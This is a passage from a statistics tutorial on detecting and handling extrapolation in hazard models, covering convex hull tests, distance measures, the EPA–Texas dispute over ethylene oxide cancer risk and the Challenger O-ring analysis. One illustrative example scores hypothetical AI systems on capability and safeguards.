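   |g1(x) − g2(x)| ≤ (L1 + L2) × |x − x*|

The linear and log-linear curves that both pass through 17 events per 1,000 system-years at level 4 illustrate the ceiling. The linear curve rises by 2.33 per level everywhere, while the log-linear curve's slope increases to 12.4 at level 12 and 51 at level 20.

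| Level | Distance from level 4 | Ceiling on the difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 118 | 34 |
| 20 | 16 | 853 | 234 |

*Events per 1,000 system-years*

The actual differences are less than a third of the ceiling. The result proves only that disagreement cannot exceed a limit that rises with distance, so disagreement itself need not rise. Two curves that level off at the same hazard agree far from the data as well as near it, and two curves that diverge at first can cross again later. In a later reply to critics, *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007), King and Zeng write that inferences farther from the data "can be" more model dependent.

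The ceiling is also hard to calculate, because L1 and L2 describe the curves in the region without data. The proof requires a limit on the curves' steepness, so it does not cover a hazard that jumps at some threshold. King and Zeng regard this condition as weak because it allows the great majority of the forms that social scientists use, but it is a substantial assumption for a machine that might start to fail in a new way at high stress.

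### Measuring distance and testing the hull

To apply the idea to several covariates, an analyst needs a distance that does not depend on their units. King and Zeng adapt a measure by the statistician John Gower. For each covariate, they take the absolute difference between two points and divide it by the range of that covariate in the data. They then average over the covariates:

G = (1/K) × sum over covariates k of |x_k − y_k| / range_k

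A value of 0.3 means that the distance between the two points is 30 percent of the distance across the data. The measure also works for yes-or-no covariates, whose difference is either 0 or 1. King and Zeng recommend reporting the share of observations near the point in question. As a rule of thumb, they define "near" using a cut-off based on how spread out the observations are. The cut-off was about 0.1 in their main application.

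The convex hull gives a simpler yes-or-no answer. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the observed points, with no negative weights and with weights that add up to 1. For observations x1 to xn, the test is therefore whether there are weights w1 to wn such that

w1 x1 + w2 x2 + ... + wn xn = x, with w1 + w2 + ... + wn = 1 and every w at least 0

With K covariates, this is a set of K + 1 linear equations. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best solution to problems with linear constraints, and its first stage checks whether any solution exists. King and Zeng use only that stage. If a solution exists, the point is inside the hull.

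This shortcut made the test practical. Earlier methods constructed the hull before locating the point relative to it, but a hull of n observations on K covariates can have on the order of n^(K/2) faces. With 1,000 observations and ten covariates, that is about a million billion. King and Zeng found that researchers had rarely attempted more than eight or nine variables, whereas their version takes seconds even with many more.

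The hull only approximates the support. In a small sample it can be too narrow, as in the hospital example, where age 90 was outside the sample but within the support. It can also be too large, because a single outlier stretches it. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes that the hull can contain large empty areas, especially when covariates are correlated or numerous. An estimate at a point inside the hull can therefore still be model dependent.

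### Capability and safeguards

A question can fail the hull test even when each covariate value is in the data. Suppose developers have run four AI systems, each scored for capability and safeguards. They added safeguards as capability rose, so the scores are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The question is the hazard of a system at (4,1), with the highest capability and the weakest safeguards. Capability 4 and safeguards 1 are both in the data, but the point (4,1) is outside the convex hull.

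Every observed system has equal capability and safeguards scores, and so does any weighted average of them. The convex hull is therefore the line segment from (1,1) to (4,4), which does not contain (4,1). No observed system is close to (4,1) either, since the Gower distance from it to each of the four systems is 0.5. For (2,2), the difference is two-thirds of the range in capability and one-third in safeguards, which average to one-half.

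A log-linear hazard model for these data is

log h = a + b × capability + c × safeguards

Where the two scores are equal, this becomes log h = a + (b + c) × capability. The data can determine the sum b + c, but not b or c separately. The hazard at (4,1) equals the hazard at (1,1) times exp(3b), so the data cannot determine it. Suppose the recorded hazard is 10 events per 1,000 system-years at (1,1) and rises by 20 percent at each step, to 17 at (4,4). Every row in the following table then fits the four systems perfectly.

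| Effect of one more level of capability | Effect of one more level of safeguards | Hazard at (4,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | × 1.2 | 10 |
| × 1.2 | none | 17 |
| × 2 | × 0.6 | 80 |
| × 3 | × 0.4 | 270 |

*Events per 1,000 system-years*

All four rows share the same functional form, so comparing log-linear with linear curves would not reveal the problem. When two covariates move exactly together, statistical software commonly drops one of them. If it drops safeguards, the estimate at (4,1) is 17, and if it drops capability, the estimate is 10. Both imply that weaker safeguards do not increase the hazard, an assumption nobody chose to make.

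Adding one system off the line makes the model estimable but hardly solves the problem. Suppose the developers also run a system at (3,2). The largest gap between capability and safeguards in the data is then 1, compared with 3 at (4,1), so (4,1) is still outside the hull. The log-linear model cubes the ratio of the hazard at (3,2) to the hazard on the line to get the ratio at (4,1). If the new system has 20 events per 1,000 system-years, the estimate at (4,1) is 46, but if it has 25, the estimate is 90. With 1,000 system-years of exposure, a difference of five events is about one standard deviation of chance variation.

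The example also shows why an analyst must choose the covariates before running the test. If the model leaves out safeguards, the question is only about capability 4, which is in the data, so the test does not flag it. *Everything all at once* (2025) makes a similar point when it applies a seven-dimensional hull to data on pesticide exposure. A hull built from the exposures alone is less restrictive than one that also accounts for people's other characteristics, so it finds only some of the positivity problems.

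### How many questions about democracy the data can answer

King and Zeng tested the method on data from the State Failure Task Force, a project that studied why states collapse. Each row describes one country in one year, with its type of government, openness to trade, infant mortality, population density, share of the population in the military and effectiveness of the legislature. For each row, they changed only the type of government and checked whether the result was inside the hull.

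Some results matched common sense. An autocratic Canada and a fully democratic Saudi Arabia, both in 1996, were outside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990, just after its transition, and a fully democratic Hungary in 1989, just before its transition, were inside. About a quarter of the observations were within a Gower distance of 0.1 of the Hungarian case, and almost none were that close to the Saudi one.

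King and Zeng then turned every autocracy into a full democracy and every full democracy into an autocracy, which gave 5,814 hypothetical country-years. Only 28.4 percent were inside the hull. The table splits this result by direction and adds changes that involve partial democracies.

| Change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
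| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

The asymmetry follows from how the test treats categories. A weighted average of cases can be a full democracy only if all the weight is on full democracies. An autocracy turned into a democracy is inside the hull only if its other characteristics fall within the range of combinations found among real democracies. More than half of the democracies had characteristics within the range of the autocracies, but fewer than a fifth of the autocracies fell within the range of the democracies. The autocracies in the data evidently covered a wider range of conditions, so a policy question about spreading democracy is harder to answer from these data than one about losing it.

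These figures do not depend on the outcome variable, so the same 71.6 percent of hypothetical country-years would need extrapolation in a study of state failure, war or economic growth that used these covariates. Far more country-years stayed inside the hull when the change was smaller, beginning or ending at partial democracy. Points inside the hull could still have little data nearby, as the average share of the data within a distance of 0.1 was between 6 and 15 percent.

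### The objection that the test is too strict

In a comment published in 2008, the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis and the economist Alexander Michaelides argued that the hull test is too conservative. In a Monte Carlo study, they simulated many data sets in which each unit had a 50 percent chance of treatment regardless of its covariates, so treated and untreated units came from the same population and deterministic positivity held. Many points still fell outside the hull, and the share grew as they added covariates or reduced the sample size. They proposed defining extrapolation by the population's support instead, so that none of these points would count as extrapolations.

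King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the population's support is almost never known and is often too wide to be useful. Suppose a covariate takes the values 0, 1 and 3 in the data. If the analyst assumes it follows a Poisson distribution, 200 is within the support, because a Poisson variable can be any whole number from zero up. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the support includes every real number, so no value counts as an extrapolation.

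They also reran the simulation and measured how far each unit was from the most similar unit in the other group. This distance also grew with more covariates and smaller samples, so the test was detecting a real lack of nearby data. To illustrate how quickly the data thin out, they divide each of ten covariates into ten groups, which makes ten billion cells. Sambanis and Michaelides's samples had at most about a thousand observations.

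The two sides were largely answering different questions: Sambanis and Michaelides showed that the missing combinations could have occurred, while King and Zeng showed that they were absent from the sample. Their absence is a problem for anyone who must produce an estimate from one fixed sample, whether or not they could have occurred. King and Zeng concede that the population-based definition can be reasonable for an analyst who is sure of the population and the functional form, and sure that the form holds out to the point in question. But their rerun measured distance, not how much rival models disagreed, and their proof gives only an upper bound on disagreement. The exchange therefore does not establish how often estimates at points outside the hull depend heavily on the model.

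Doyle and Sambanis had found that a certain type of United Nations peacekeeping operation helped countries remain at peace after civil wars. King and Zeng found that all 122 hypothetical cases behind this result were far from the data. They then added one term to the model to let the operation's effect vary with the length of the war. By their account, the new model fitted about as well but led to different conclusions. Doyle and Sambanis disputed that the two models fitted equally well. The case supports the convex hull test, but it is a single example chosen by the people who devised the test.

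### What happens with many covariates

Machine-learning researchers have since found a more extreme version of the same difficulty. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing data. They cite a theorem showing that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the hull as d grows, unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d data points. For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points.

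The problem starts well below 100 dimensions. In one experiment, Balestriero and colleagues used about a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They turned each image into 512 numbers with a trained neural network and kept a random selection of these. With 10 numbers per image, 90 percent of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

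Strong correlation among the covariates does not necessarily reduce the amount of data needed. Balestriero and colleagues also generated points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. Although a single number describes each point's position on the curve, the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. This growth was absent only when the data lay in a flat subspace, such as a straight line or a plane.

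Image classifiers are accurate on test images outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to performance. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees with them about where neural networks operate, because most test samples were inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, just before the output. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees, however, that membership is the wrong criterion, and found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are outside the hull but not very far outside. The extrapolation was about 27 percent of the hull's diameter.

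These results limit what can be concluded from a failed hull test, but they do not show that extrapolation is safe. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so every kind of image in the test could have appeared in training, and the positivity violations were therefore stochastic. A classifier's success on such images is not evidence about covariate values that the data-generating process could not have produced.

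For hazard models, the test is most informative with a handful of covariates and a sample that is large relative to their number. Even with one covariate, a new unit from the same population falls outside the range of 100 earlier ones about 2 percent of the time, so some false alarms are unavoidable. With 30 covariates, nearly every unit fails, and the result no longer distinguishes a mild extrapolation from an extreme one. To check for this, the analyst can run the test on some units held back from the data. If most of those also fail, failure by the point of interest carries little information, and the analyst should look at its distance from the data instead.

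Different measures of distance can give different results. The average Gower distance to the four systems in the capability example is 0.5 from both (4,1) and (1,1), even though (1,1) is one of the four. Gower's measure treats each covariate separately, so it does not reflect that capability and safeguards always moved together. Counting nearby observations, as King and Zeng recommend, works better here than averaging. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) reviews measures based on leverage, which compare a point's distance from the centre of the data with the spread of the data in that direction. The four systems have no spread perpendicular to the line they lie on, so (4,1) is infinitely far away by such a measure.

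*Everything all at once* describes a measure for when the analyst moves an observed unit to a new covariate value. The measure is the distance from the new point to the hull divided by the distance the unit moved. Lowering the safeguards of the system at (4,4) from 4 to 1 moves it a distance of 3, to a point 2.1 from the line, so the ratio is 0.71.

Ring and Schomaker instead count "effective data points". An observation counts as 1 if it is exactly at the point of interest, and as less the farther away it is. The analyst sets how quickly the count falls by deciding how different an observation must be to be half as informative. With their suggested default settings, the four systems add up to 1.2 effective data points at (2.5, 2.5), in the middle of the line, and to 0.06 at (4, 1). The choice of settings is an assumption about how smooth the hazard is, but the analyst has to state it openly.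 Ring and Schomaker acknowledge that even this count can be too pessimistic with very many covariates, because no observation may be close in every dimension.

### Responding to a failed check

The right response depends on the kind of violation. Collecting more data of the same kind can remove a stochastic violation if the covariates have few possible values, and can shrink the gaps if the covariates are continuous, but it can't fix a deterministic violation. For that case, the options that Cole, Westreich and Zivich give are to restrict the population, change the quantity being estimated, or accept a parametric assumption. Restricting the population means answering the question only for the units that the data cover. In the democracy study, that would leave 28.4 percent of the country-years, and the average effect among them could differ from the average effect among all country-years.

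King and Zeng list similar options for a question that is too far from the data. A researcher can replace it with a closer one, use the data to test other consequences of the same theory, use theory to choose between the models, or report the extra uncertainty. They also suggest collecting observations nearer to the point of interest, though not necessarily at it. In the capability example, the model cubes whatever multiple is estimated from the system at (3,2), so a multiple that is 25 percent too high makes the estimate at (4,1) 95 percent too high. With a system at (4,2) instead, the same error would make the estimate only 40 percent too high. But running that system would expose people to some of the danger that the estimate is meant to help them avoid. If the developers judge it too risky, they have to work with the data they have and find out how much the estimates from rival models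 differ at (4,1).

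## Refitting with rival functional forms: ethylene oxide and cancer

Estimates of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, depend heavily on the functional form fitted to the data. Several health agencies classify the gas as a human carcinogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state of Texas fitted survival models with different functional forms to data on the same group of workers, and their estimates of cancer risk per unit of gas in the air differ by a factor of about 2,200.

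### The workers and the neighbours

The data come from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which has followed 18,235 workers from 14 plants that sterilised medical supplies or spices. Investigators estimated each worker's exposure from job title, department, plant and year, using a regression model built on more than 2,000 air samples from the mid-1970s and 1980s (Kelly-Reif, Bertke and colleagues, 2025, *Exposure to ethylene oxide and relative rates of female breast cancer mortality*).

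The covariate is cumulative exposure in ppm-days, the concentration in parts per million multiplied by the number of days. Ten years at 1 ppm equals 3,650 ppm-days. Because cancers take years to develop, the analyses regulators used apply a 15-year lag, excluding exposure in the 15 years before the date of comparison. A worker who started 12 years before that date therefore has a lagged exposure of zero.

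California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) reviewed the evidence for a new state risk value. Its *Ethylene Oxide Cancer Inhalation Unit Risk Factor* (2026) reports two main outcomes: 53 deaths from lymphoid cancer, a group of cancers of the white blood cells, among 17,530 workers, and 233 breast cancer diagnoses among 5,139 women.

Regulators want to know the risk to people who live near plants that make or use ethylene oxide. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, measured average concentrations of 50 to 172 parts per trillion (ppt) at three residential sites in Texas, near the country's largest emitter. Residents are exposed all day and all year, so EPA's method multiplies their exposure by about three to make it comparable with a worker's. Seventy years at 172 ppt (0.000172 ppm) then amounts to about 13 ppm-days, compared with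 an average of about 9,800 in the cohort.

### Five forms and an 800-fold spread

In a 2011 paper, the cohort's investigators and two EPA scientists compared functional forms for breast cancer, using Cox models with the lagged cumulative dose d as the covariate. In place of the usual factor exp(bd), they tried five forms in which the relative rate is 1 plus a term for the dose.

They then converted each fitted curve into a concentration in air. They assumed a constant concentration from birth, worked out the lagged dose at each age, multiplied the national breast cancer rate at that age by the relative rate, and added up the risk to age 85, allowing for deaths from other causes. Finally, they varied the concentration until the lifetime excess risk reached 1 percent, where

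excess risk = (risk if exposed − risk if unexposed) / (1 − risk if unexposed)

The lifetime risk for unexposed women was 14.7 percent.

| Form | Relative rate at dose d | AIC | Concentration for 1% excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 + bd | 1952.3 | 0.0400 ppm |
| Linear-exponential | 1 + bd exp(cd) | 1951.8 | 0.0113 ppm |
| Two-piece line | 1 + bd, with a new slope above 5,800 ppm-days | 1950.9 | 0.0100 ppm |
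| Square root | 1 + b√d | 1949.5 | 0.0016 ppm |
| Logarithmic | 1 + b log d | 1954.3 | 0.00005 ppm |

*A lower AIC is better*

The investigators judged that all five models fitted the data reasonably well, yet the highest concentration is 800 times the lowest. The lowest, 0.00005 ppm (50 ppt), is what the Environmental Integrity Project measured at the cleanest of its three sites. A woman who breathed that air for life would have an excess breast cancer risk of 1 in 100 on the logarithmic curve and about 1 in 80,000 on the straight line.

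The spread comes from the slopes near zero. In this cohort, breast cancer rates rise quickly at low doses and then flatten. A straight line has a single slope, so workers with tens of thousands of ppm-days pull it down even near zero. The two-piece line has a separate slope for doses below 5,800 ppm-days. When the investigators dropped the top 5 percent of exposures, the concentration estimated from the straight line fell by half, to 0.020 ppm, while the estimate from the two-piece line changed by about 10 percent. The linear-exponential curve also starts out nearly straight and flattens later, so its result is close to that of the two-piece line.

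The slope of the square root curve is b/(2√d), which increases without limit as the dose approaches zero. The logarithmic curve is steeper still at low doses, because every tenfold cut in the dose lowers the relative rate by the same amount. Since log 0 is undefined, analysts usually add 1 to the dose. If a straight line, a square root curve and a logarithmic curve all give a relative rate of 1.5 at 5,000 ppm-days, then at 10 ppm-days the hazard is 0.1 percent above the baseline on the straight line, 2.2 percent above it on the square root curve and 14 percent above it on the logarithmic curve.

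The investigators recommended the two-piece line partly for a practical reason. EPA usually draws a straight line from the point of 1 percent risk down to zero dose and uses it to estimate lower risks. With a square root curve, starting from the point of 0.1 percent risk instead would make that line ten times steeper. The two-piece line avoids this arbitrary choice of starting point because it is already straight near zero, but this convenience is not evidence that the true curve is straight there.

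### Inside the range but short of data

Thirteen ppm-days is inside the range of the data. Of the 232 women with breast cancer in the 2011 analysis, 62 had a lagged exposure of zero, and the top tenth of the exposed cases had more than 25,000 ppm-days. An estimate at this dose therefore passes a range or convex hull check on dose. It would even pass a Gower distance check, because 13 ppm-days differs from the exposure of a large group of workers by less than 0.1% of the range.

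These checks are not enough here because regulators are asking about the small difference between the hazards at 13 ppm-days and at zero. The workers at zero determine only the baseline. Estimating how fast the hazard rises from there requires many workers with small exposures above zero, and the cohort has few. The lowest tenth of the exposed breast cancer cases, 17 women, spans 1 to 355 ppm-days. For lymphoid cancer, OEHHA reports that no exposed case had less than 100 ppm-days.

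Adding similar workers to the cohort would hardly help. On the curve EPA chose for lymphoid cancer, an exposure of 13 ppm-days raises the hazard by about 1 percent. A study would need about 80,000 cases in each of two equally large groups to detect a difference that small at two standard errors, and this cohort has 53 cases in total.

### Two agencies and one cohort

In its 2016 assessment, EPA fitted lymphoid cancer with a two-piece line whose slope changes at 1,600 ppm-days, called the knot. Below the knot, each ppm-day adds 0.000758 to the relative rate, which reaches 2.2 at the knot. EPA used only this lower piece to estimate risk at neighbourhood concentrations. It treated breast cancer the same way, with a knot at 5,750 ppm-days, and combined the two risks.

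The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality used the standard Cox form, exp(bd), in its 2020 assessment. This log-linear form gave the higher estimate in the pump example, where the load of interest was above the data, but it gives the lower estimate here because the exposures of interest are at the low end. With a positive b, exp(bd) can only curve upwards, so b has to be small to fit the flattened rates at the highest exposures. The same small b sets the slope near zero exposure. EPA tested this by refitting the Cox form without the most exposed workers. According to OEHHA, the slope rose more than 25-fold without the top 40 percent of exposures and more than 100-fold without the top 55 percent.

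| | EPA (2016) | Texas (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional form | Two-piece line | exp(bd) |
| Cancers | Lymphoid and breast | Lymphoid |
| Outcome | Diagnoses | Deaths |
| Sex | Women and men | Men |
| Lifetime risk per ppm | 5.5 | 0.00246 |
| Concentration for a risk of 1 in 10,000 | 18 ppt | 41,000 ppt |

*Both risk values exclude the adjustment for children's greater sensitivity, which lowers EPA's 18 ppt to about 11 ppt*

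The risk per ppm is a slope for small concentrations, so it can exceed 1. Some of the gap between the two values comes from differences other than the curve. OEHHA calculates that using diagnoses instead of deaths accounts for a factor of 2.2 and that adding breast cancer raises the EPA value by about 13 percent. Leaving out women raised the Texas value slightly. Without these differences, the values would still differ by a factor of roughly 1,000, most of which OEHHA attributes to the functional form.

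Neither agency's confidence limits come close to covering the other's estimate. Both agencies based their values on an upper limit for the slope, to be cautious. EPA's upper limit for lymphoid cancer is about four times its central estimate, and Texas's is about 2.4 times.

### Arguments about fit

For lymphoid cancer, the AIC was 462.1 for EPA's two-piece line and 464.4 for the Texas model. By the usual conversion, a gap of 2.3 points means that the data support the first model about three times as strongly, which is weak evidence for choosing between risks a thousandfold apart. The National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025), which Texas requested, similarly found that the AIC values did not favour either model. It also found that Texas had misread its significance tests, because neither model is a special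 case of the other.

EPA considered more than AIC when it chose a model. A knot at 100 ppm-days had a lower AIC (461.4) than the chosen knot at 1,600 ppm-days. But no exposed cases fell below 100 ppm-days, while thirteen lymphoid cancer deaths fell below 1,600. With the lower knot, the slope below 100 ppm-days therefore came mostly from workers with higher exposures. It was nearly vertical and implied risks that EPA considered implausible. EPA also rejected logarithmic models with relatively good AICs because they were too steep near zero.

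EPA and OEHHA relied instead on how well each curve fits at low exposures. They compared the curves with relative rates for workers grouped by exposure, which rise steeply and then level off. The National Academies committee agreed that fit at the low end should come first and concluded that the two-piece line may match the shape there better. It added that even the lowest workplace exposures may exceed what the public breathes, so such data are not the most suitable basis for public limits. So although the committee preferred the two-piece line, it did not endorse that line's value at 13 ppm-days.

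In *Comments on the Draft Cancer Inhalation Unit Risk (IUR) Factor* (2026), an industry submission to California for a panel of the American Chemistry Council, Li, Bus and colleagues object to judging fit by groups, arguing that the pattern changes with the number of groups. They also point out that each model estimates its own baseline, so the heights of the curves are not comparable on one graph. OEHHA acknowledges this in a note to its own figure, saying that only the general shapes are comparable. The objection weakens arguments based on how far the Texas curve lies below the group estimates, but it does not explain why the Cox slope rises so much when the most exposed workers are left out.

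Texas also ran what it called a reality check, using each model to predict the number of lymphoid cancer deaths in the cohort. The Cox model came close, while the two-piece line predicted far too many. But Texas took the baseline from death rates in the general population, and people who hold jobs tend to be healthier than average. The National Academies committee considered this a serious flaw and recommended cross-validation, in which the analyst fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation is a fairer test of fit, but only at doses the workers received.

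### Arguments about biology

OEHHA argues that a straight line is the most plausible shape at low doses because ethylene oxide damages DNA directly. But the Texas curve is also nearly straight at neighbourhood doses, since exp(bd) is almost exactly 1 + bd when bd is small. The two agencies' models therefore differ near zero only in slope, which the argument from DNA damage does not determine.

The bend in EPA's curve needs an explanation. OEHHA notes that rates level off at high exposures in many studies of workers and lists possible reasons. Susceptible workers may already have died, healthier workers may stay in the job longer and so build up the largest doses, enzymes may become saturated, or the exposure estimates may be wrong. Li and colleagues reply that experiments with ethylene oxide suggest the opposite shape. They report that DNA damage and mutations in animals rise slowly at low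 concentrations and faster at high ones, perhaps because the body can no longer detoxify all of the gas. They add that smokers inhale ethylene oxide in cigarette smoke but do not have the extra lymphoid cancers that EPA's slope would predict.

If the smoking comparison is valid, it is the more useful of the two arguments because it tests the slope in people at lower doses. Its validity depends on how much ethylene oxide smokers absorb and on whether other effects of smoking could hide an excess of cancers.

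The two sides also disagree about the doses. Li and colleagues say that the lymphoid cancer cases received more than 80 percent of their exposure before 1978, when there were few or no measurements, and that the exposure model underestimates the early levels. If the true doses were higher, the risk per ppm-day would be lower. OEHHA replies that the model explained 85 percent of the variation in an independent set of samples, but those samples cannot validate estimates for years with no samples. OEHHA also thinks that exposure errors would have to be very large to turn a truly straight line into the observed curve.

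### What 23 more years of follow-up added

Kelly-Reif and colleagues extended the follow-up of the women from 1998 to 2021 and analysed 181 breast cancer deaths among 7,549 workers, lagging exposure by 20 years. Women with up to 500 ppm-days of lagged exposure died of breast cancer at 2.3 times the rate of women with none (95 percent interval 1.1 to 4.8). One of the four researchers, Leslie Stayner, has given expert opinion for plaintiffs in lawsuits over ethylene oxide.

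A power curve, (d + 1)^b, fitted best. A straight line through all the data fitted poorly. A straight line fitted only to exposures below 1,000 ppm-days was much steeper and agreed well with the power curve in that range. The table extends all three to 10 ppm-days, close to the lifetime dose in the most polluted of the Texas neighbourhoods.

| Form | 3,650 ppm-days | 365 ppm-days | 10 ppm-days |
|---|---|---|---|
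| Power curve | 215% | 128% | 40% |
| Straight line, exposures below 1,000 only | not applicable | 105% | 3% |
| Straight line, all exposures | 16% | 1.6% | 0.04% |

*Increase in the breast cancer death rate. The figures for 10 ppm-days are calculated from the published fits*

The new deaths are evidence against a single shallow line, and so against the low risks it implies, but they do not establish the risk in the neighbourhoods. The power curve and the restricted line nearly agree at 365 ppm-days, where there are data, but differ by a factor of about 14 at 10 ppm-days.

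The comparison group may also explain part of the steep start. Women with no lagged exposure died of breast cancer at 0.83 times the national rate, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.13. If that rate is low partly by chance, every exposed group looks worse, and a curve that has to start from 1 at zero dose must rise steeply from there. Kelly-Reif and colleagues attribute low rates like this one to the better health of employed people and give more weight to comparisons among the workers.

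### The rules at the end of 2026

California has sided with EPA's 2016 analysis. In May 2026 it proposed a value of 5.5 per ppm, 34 times its existing value of 0.16, which came from animal studies. The public comment period closed on 29 July, according to OEHHA's *Amendment to Notice of Public Comment Period and Workshops* (2026). A scientific review panel must still review the draft.

EPA has moved away from the 2016 value. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) explains that this value was about 60 times the one EPA had used in 2006, and that EPA relied on the increase to justify stricter limits for larger sterilisation plants in 2024. Kann's *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules* (2025) reported that President Trump had given sterilisation plants two more years to comply. In March 2026, EPA's *National Emission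 Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) reopened the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA Eases Controls in Proposed Ethylene Oxide Rule* (2026) reported that the proposal would remove the limits based on cancer risk. EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

EPA now argues mainly that the Clean Air Act did not allow a second review of the risk. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that EPA also criticises the 2016 value as too cautious and suggests that the gas could be "five times safer". A factor of five is far smaller than the gap between the EPA and Texas models.

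A separate 2024 rule covers chemical plants that emit the gas. The Environmental Integrity Project counts 52 plants that received exemptions in July 2025 and 20 more that received them a year later. Gardiner (2026) reports in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* that the administration is rewriting this rule too.

### Choosing the forms and reporting the spread

An analyst should choose rival forms that behave differently at the exposure in question. If all the forms are nearly straight near zero, with similar slopes, their estimates will agree there more closely than the data justify. For an exposure at the low end of the data, the set should include a form with one slope throughout, one with a separate slope at low doses and one that keeps getting steeper towards zero. For an exposure above the data, it should include forms that level off, rise in a straight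 line and rise exponentially. The analyst should fix this list before seeing the results, then vary the settings within each form, such as the knot or the lag. Refitting without the observations farthest from the exposure in question shows how much they affect the estimate.

Fit statistics can rule out forms that fit the data badly, such as the straight line through all exposures in the latest follow-up. They cannot show which of the remaining forms is best where data are thin, because a score such as the AIC measures fit across all the cases, nearly all of which are elsewhere. In the 2011 comparison, the AICs of the three best-scoring forms were within 2.3 points of each other, but the concentrations estimated from them differed by a factor of seven. Small differences in AIC can also depend on how the analyst counts parameters. The two-piece line's AIC includes a penalty for its two slopes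 but not for the knot, which was also chosen by searching for the best fit. Counting the knot as a parameter would add 2 points and move the form from second place to behind the linear-exponential curve.

An analyst may have good reasons to reject a form that fits the data. EPA may well be right that logarithmic curves are too steep to believe, but this judgement rests on outside knowledge about plausible cancer risks. The analyst should state that reason and still report the estimate from the rejected form.

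The report should give each form's estimate with a confidence interval, both at a covariate value with plenty of data and at the value in question, to show where the forms diverge. It should also show how much the spread depends on which forms are included. For breast cancer, the concentrations span a factor of 800 with all five forms, 25 without the logarithmic curve and 7 with only the three best-scoring forms. These ranges are not confidence intervals, because they have no stated probability of containing the true value, and a sixth form could widen any of them.

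## Deciding whether to average the models: the Challenger O-rings

After refitting, an analyst has several estimates but often needs only one to make a decision. Bayesian model averaging combines the estimates, weighting each model by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. Statisticians have argued at length about applying this method to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through. The 23 earlier flights had launched at 53 to 81 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast for this launch was 31.

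### The night before the launch

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) published the first widely known statistical analysis. Their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, describes a three-hour teleconference on the eve of the launch between NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the rocket motors. The participants looked at a chart of the seven flights with damaged O-rings. The points formed a U shape, and the group concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect in the record. Some participants disagreed and wanted to wait until it was at least 53 degrees, but Morton Thiokol recommended launching.

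The chart left out the 16 flights without damage because the people who drew it thought those flights carried no information about temperature. In Simonoff's (1999) full list of flights, all four launches below 66 degrees had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66 degrees or above. A hazard estimate also needs the flights without damage, because they count towards the total exposure.

### Hazard per launch and the complementary log-log link

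When an event can happen only on separate occasions, such as launches, the hazard is the probability that it happens on a given occasion if it has not happened before. This discrete-time hazard cannot exceed 1. Analysts relate it to a covariate through a link function, which converts the probability p to a scale on which they fit a straight line. The most common link function is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)).

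The complementary log-log link follows from the proportional hazards model. Under that model, the cumulative hazard of a joint over one launch is a baseline H0 multiplied by exp(bx), and the probability of surviving the launch is exp(−H0 exp(bx)). Setting this equal to 1 − p and taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log(1 − p)) = log H0 + bx

The complementary log-log link makes the cumulative hazard per launch, −log(1 − p), log-linear in x at every temperature. With a logit link, the cumulative hazard is log(1 + exp(a + bx)), which is nearly exponential in x when the risk is low but nearly linear when the risk is high.

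The following table shows both links fitted by maximum likelihood to Simonoff's counts, with temperature as the only covariate. The outcome is erosion, meaning that gas burned the ring, which occurred in seven of 138 joints (six on each of 23 flights).

| Temperature | Probability, logit | Probability, complementary log-log | Cumulative hazard, logit | Cumulative hazard, complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
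| 75°F | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 65°F | 5.5% | 5.3% | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 53°F | 33% | 34% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 31°F | 96% | over 99.9% | 3.3 | 17 |

*Erosion per joint per launch*

At 31 degrees the probabilities look similar only because neither can exceed 100 percent. The cumulative hazards differ by a factor of five, which would matter to anyone who used the fitted hazard for a shorter exposure to the cold.

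### The logistic analysis and Lavine's objection

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley chose the logistic model after trying several alternatives. They also had leak-test pressure as a covariate, but it did not seem strongly related to failure. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, summarises their result for erosion of one joint at 31 degrees as a distribution with a median of 0.95, a mean of 0.88 and a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.

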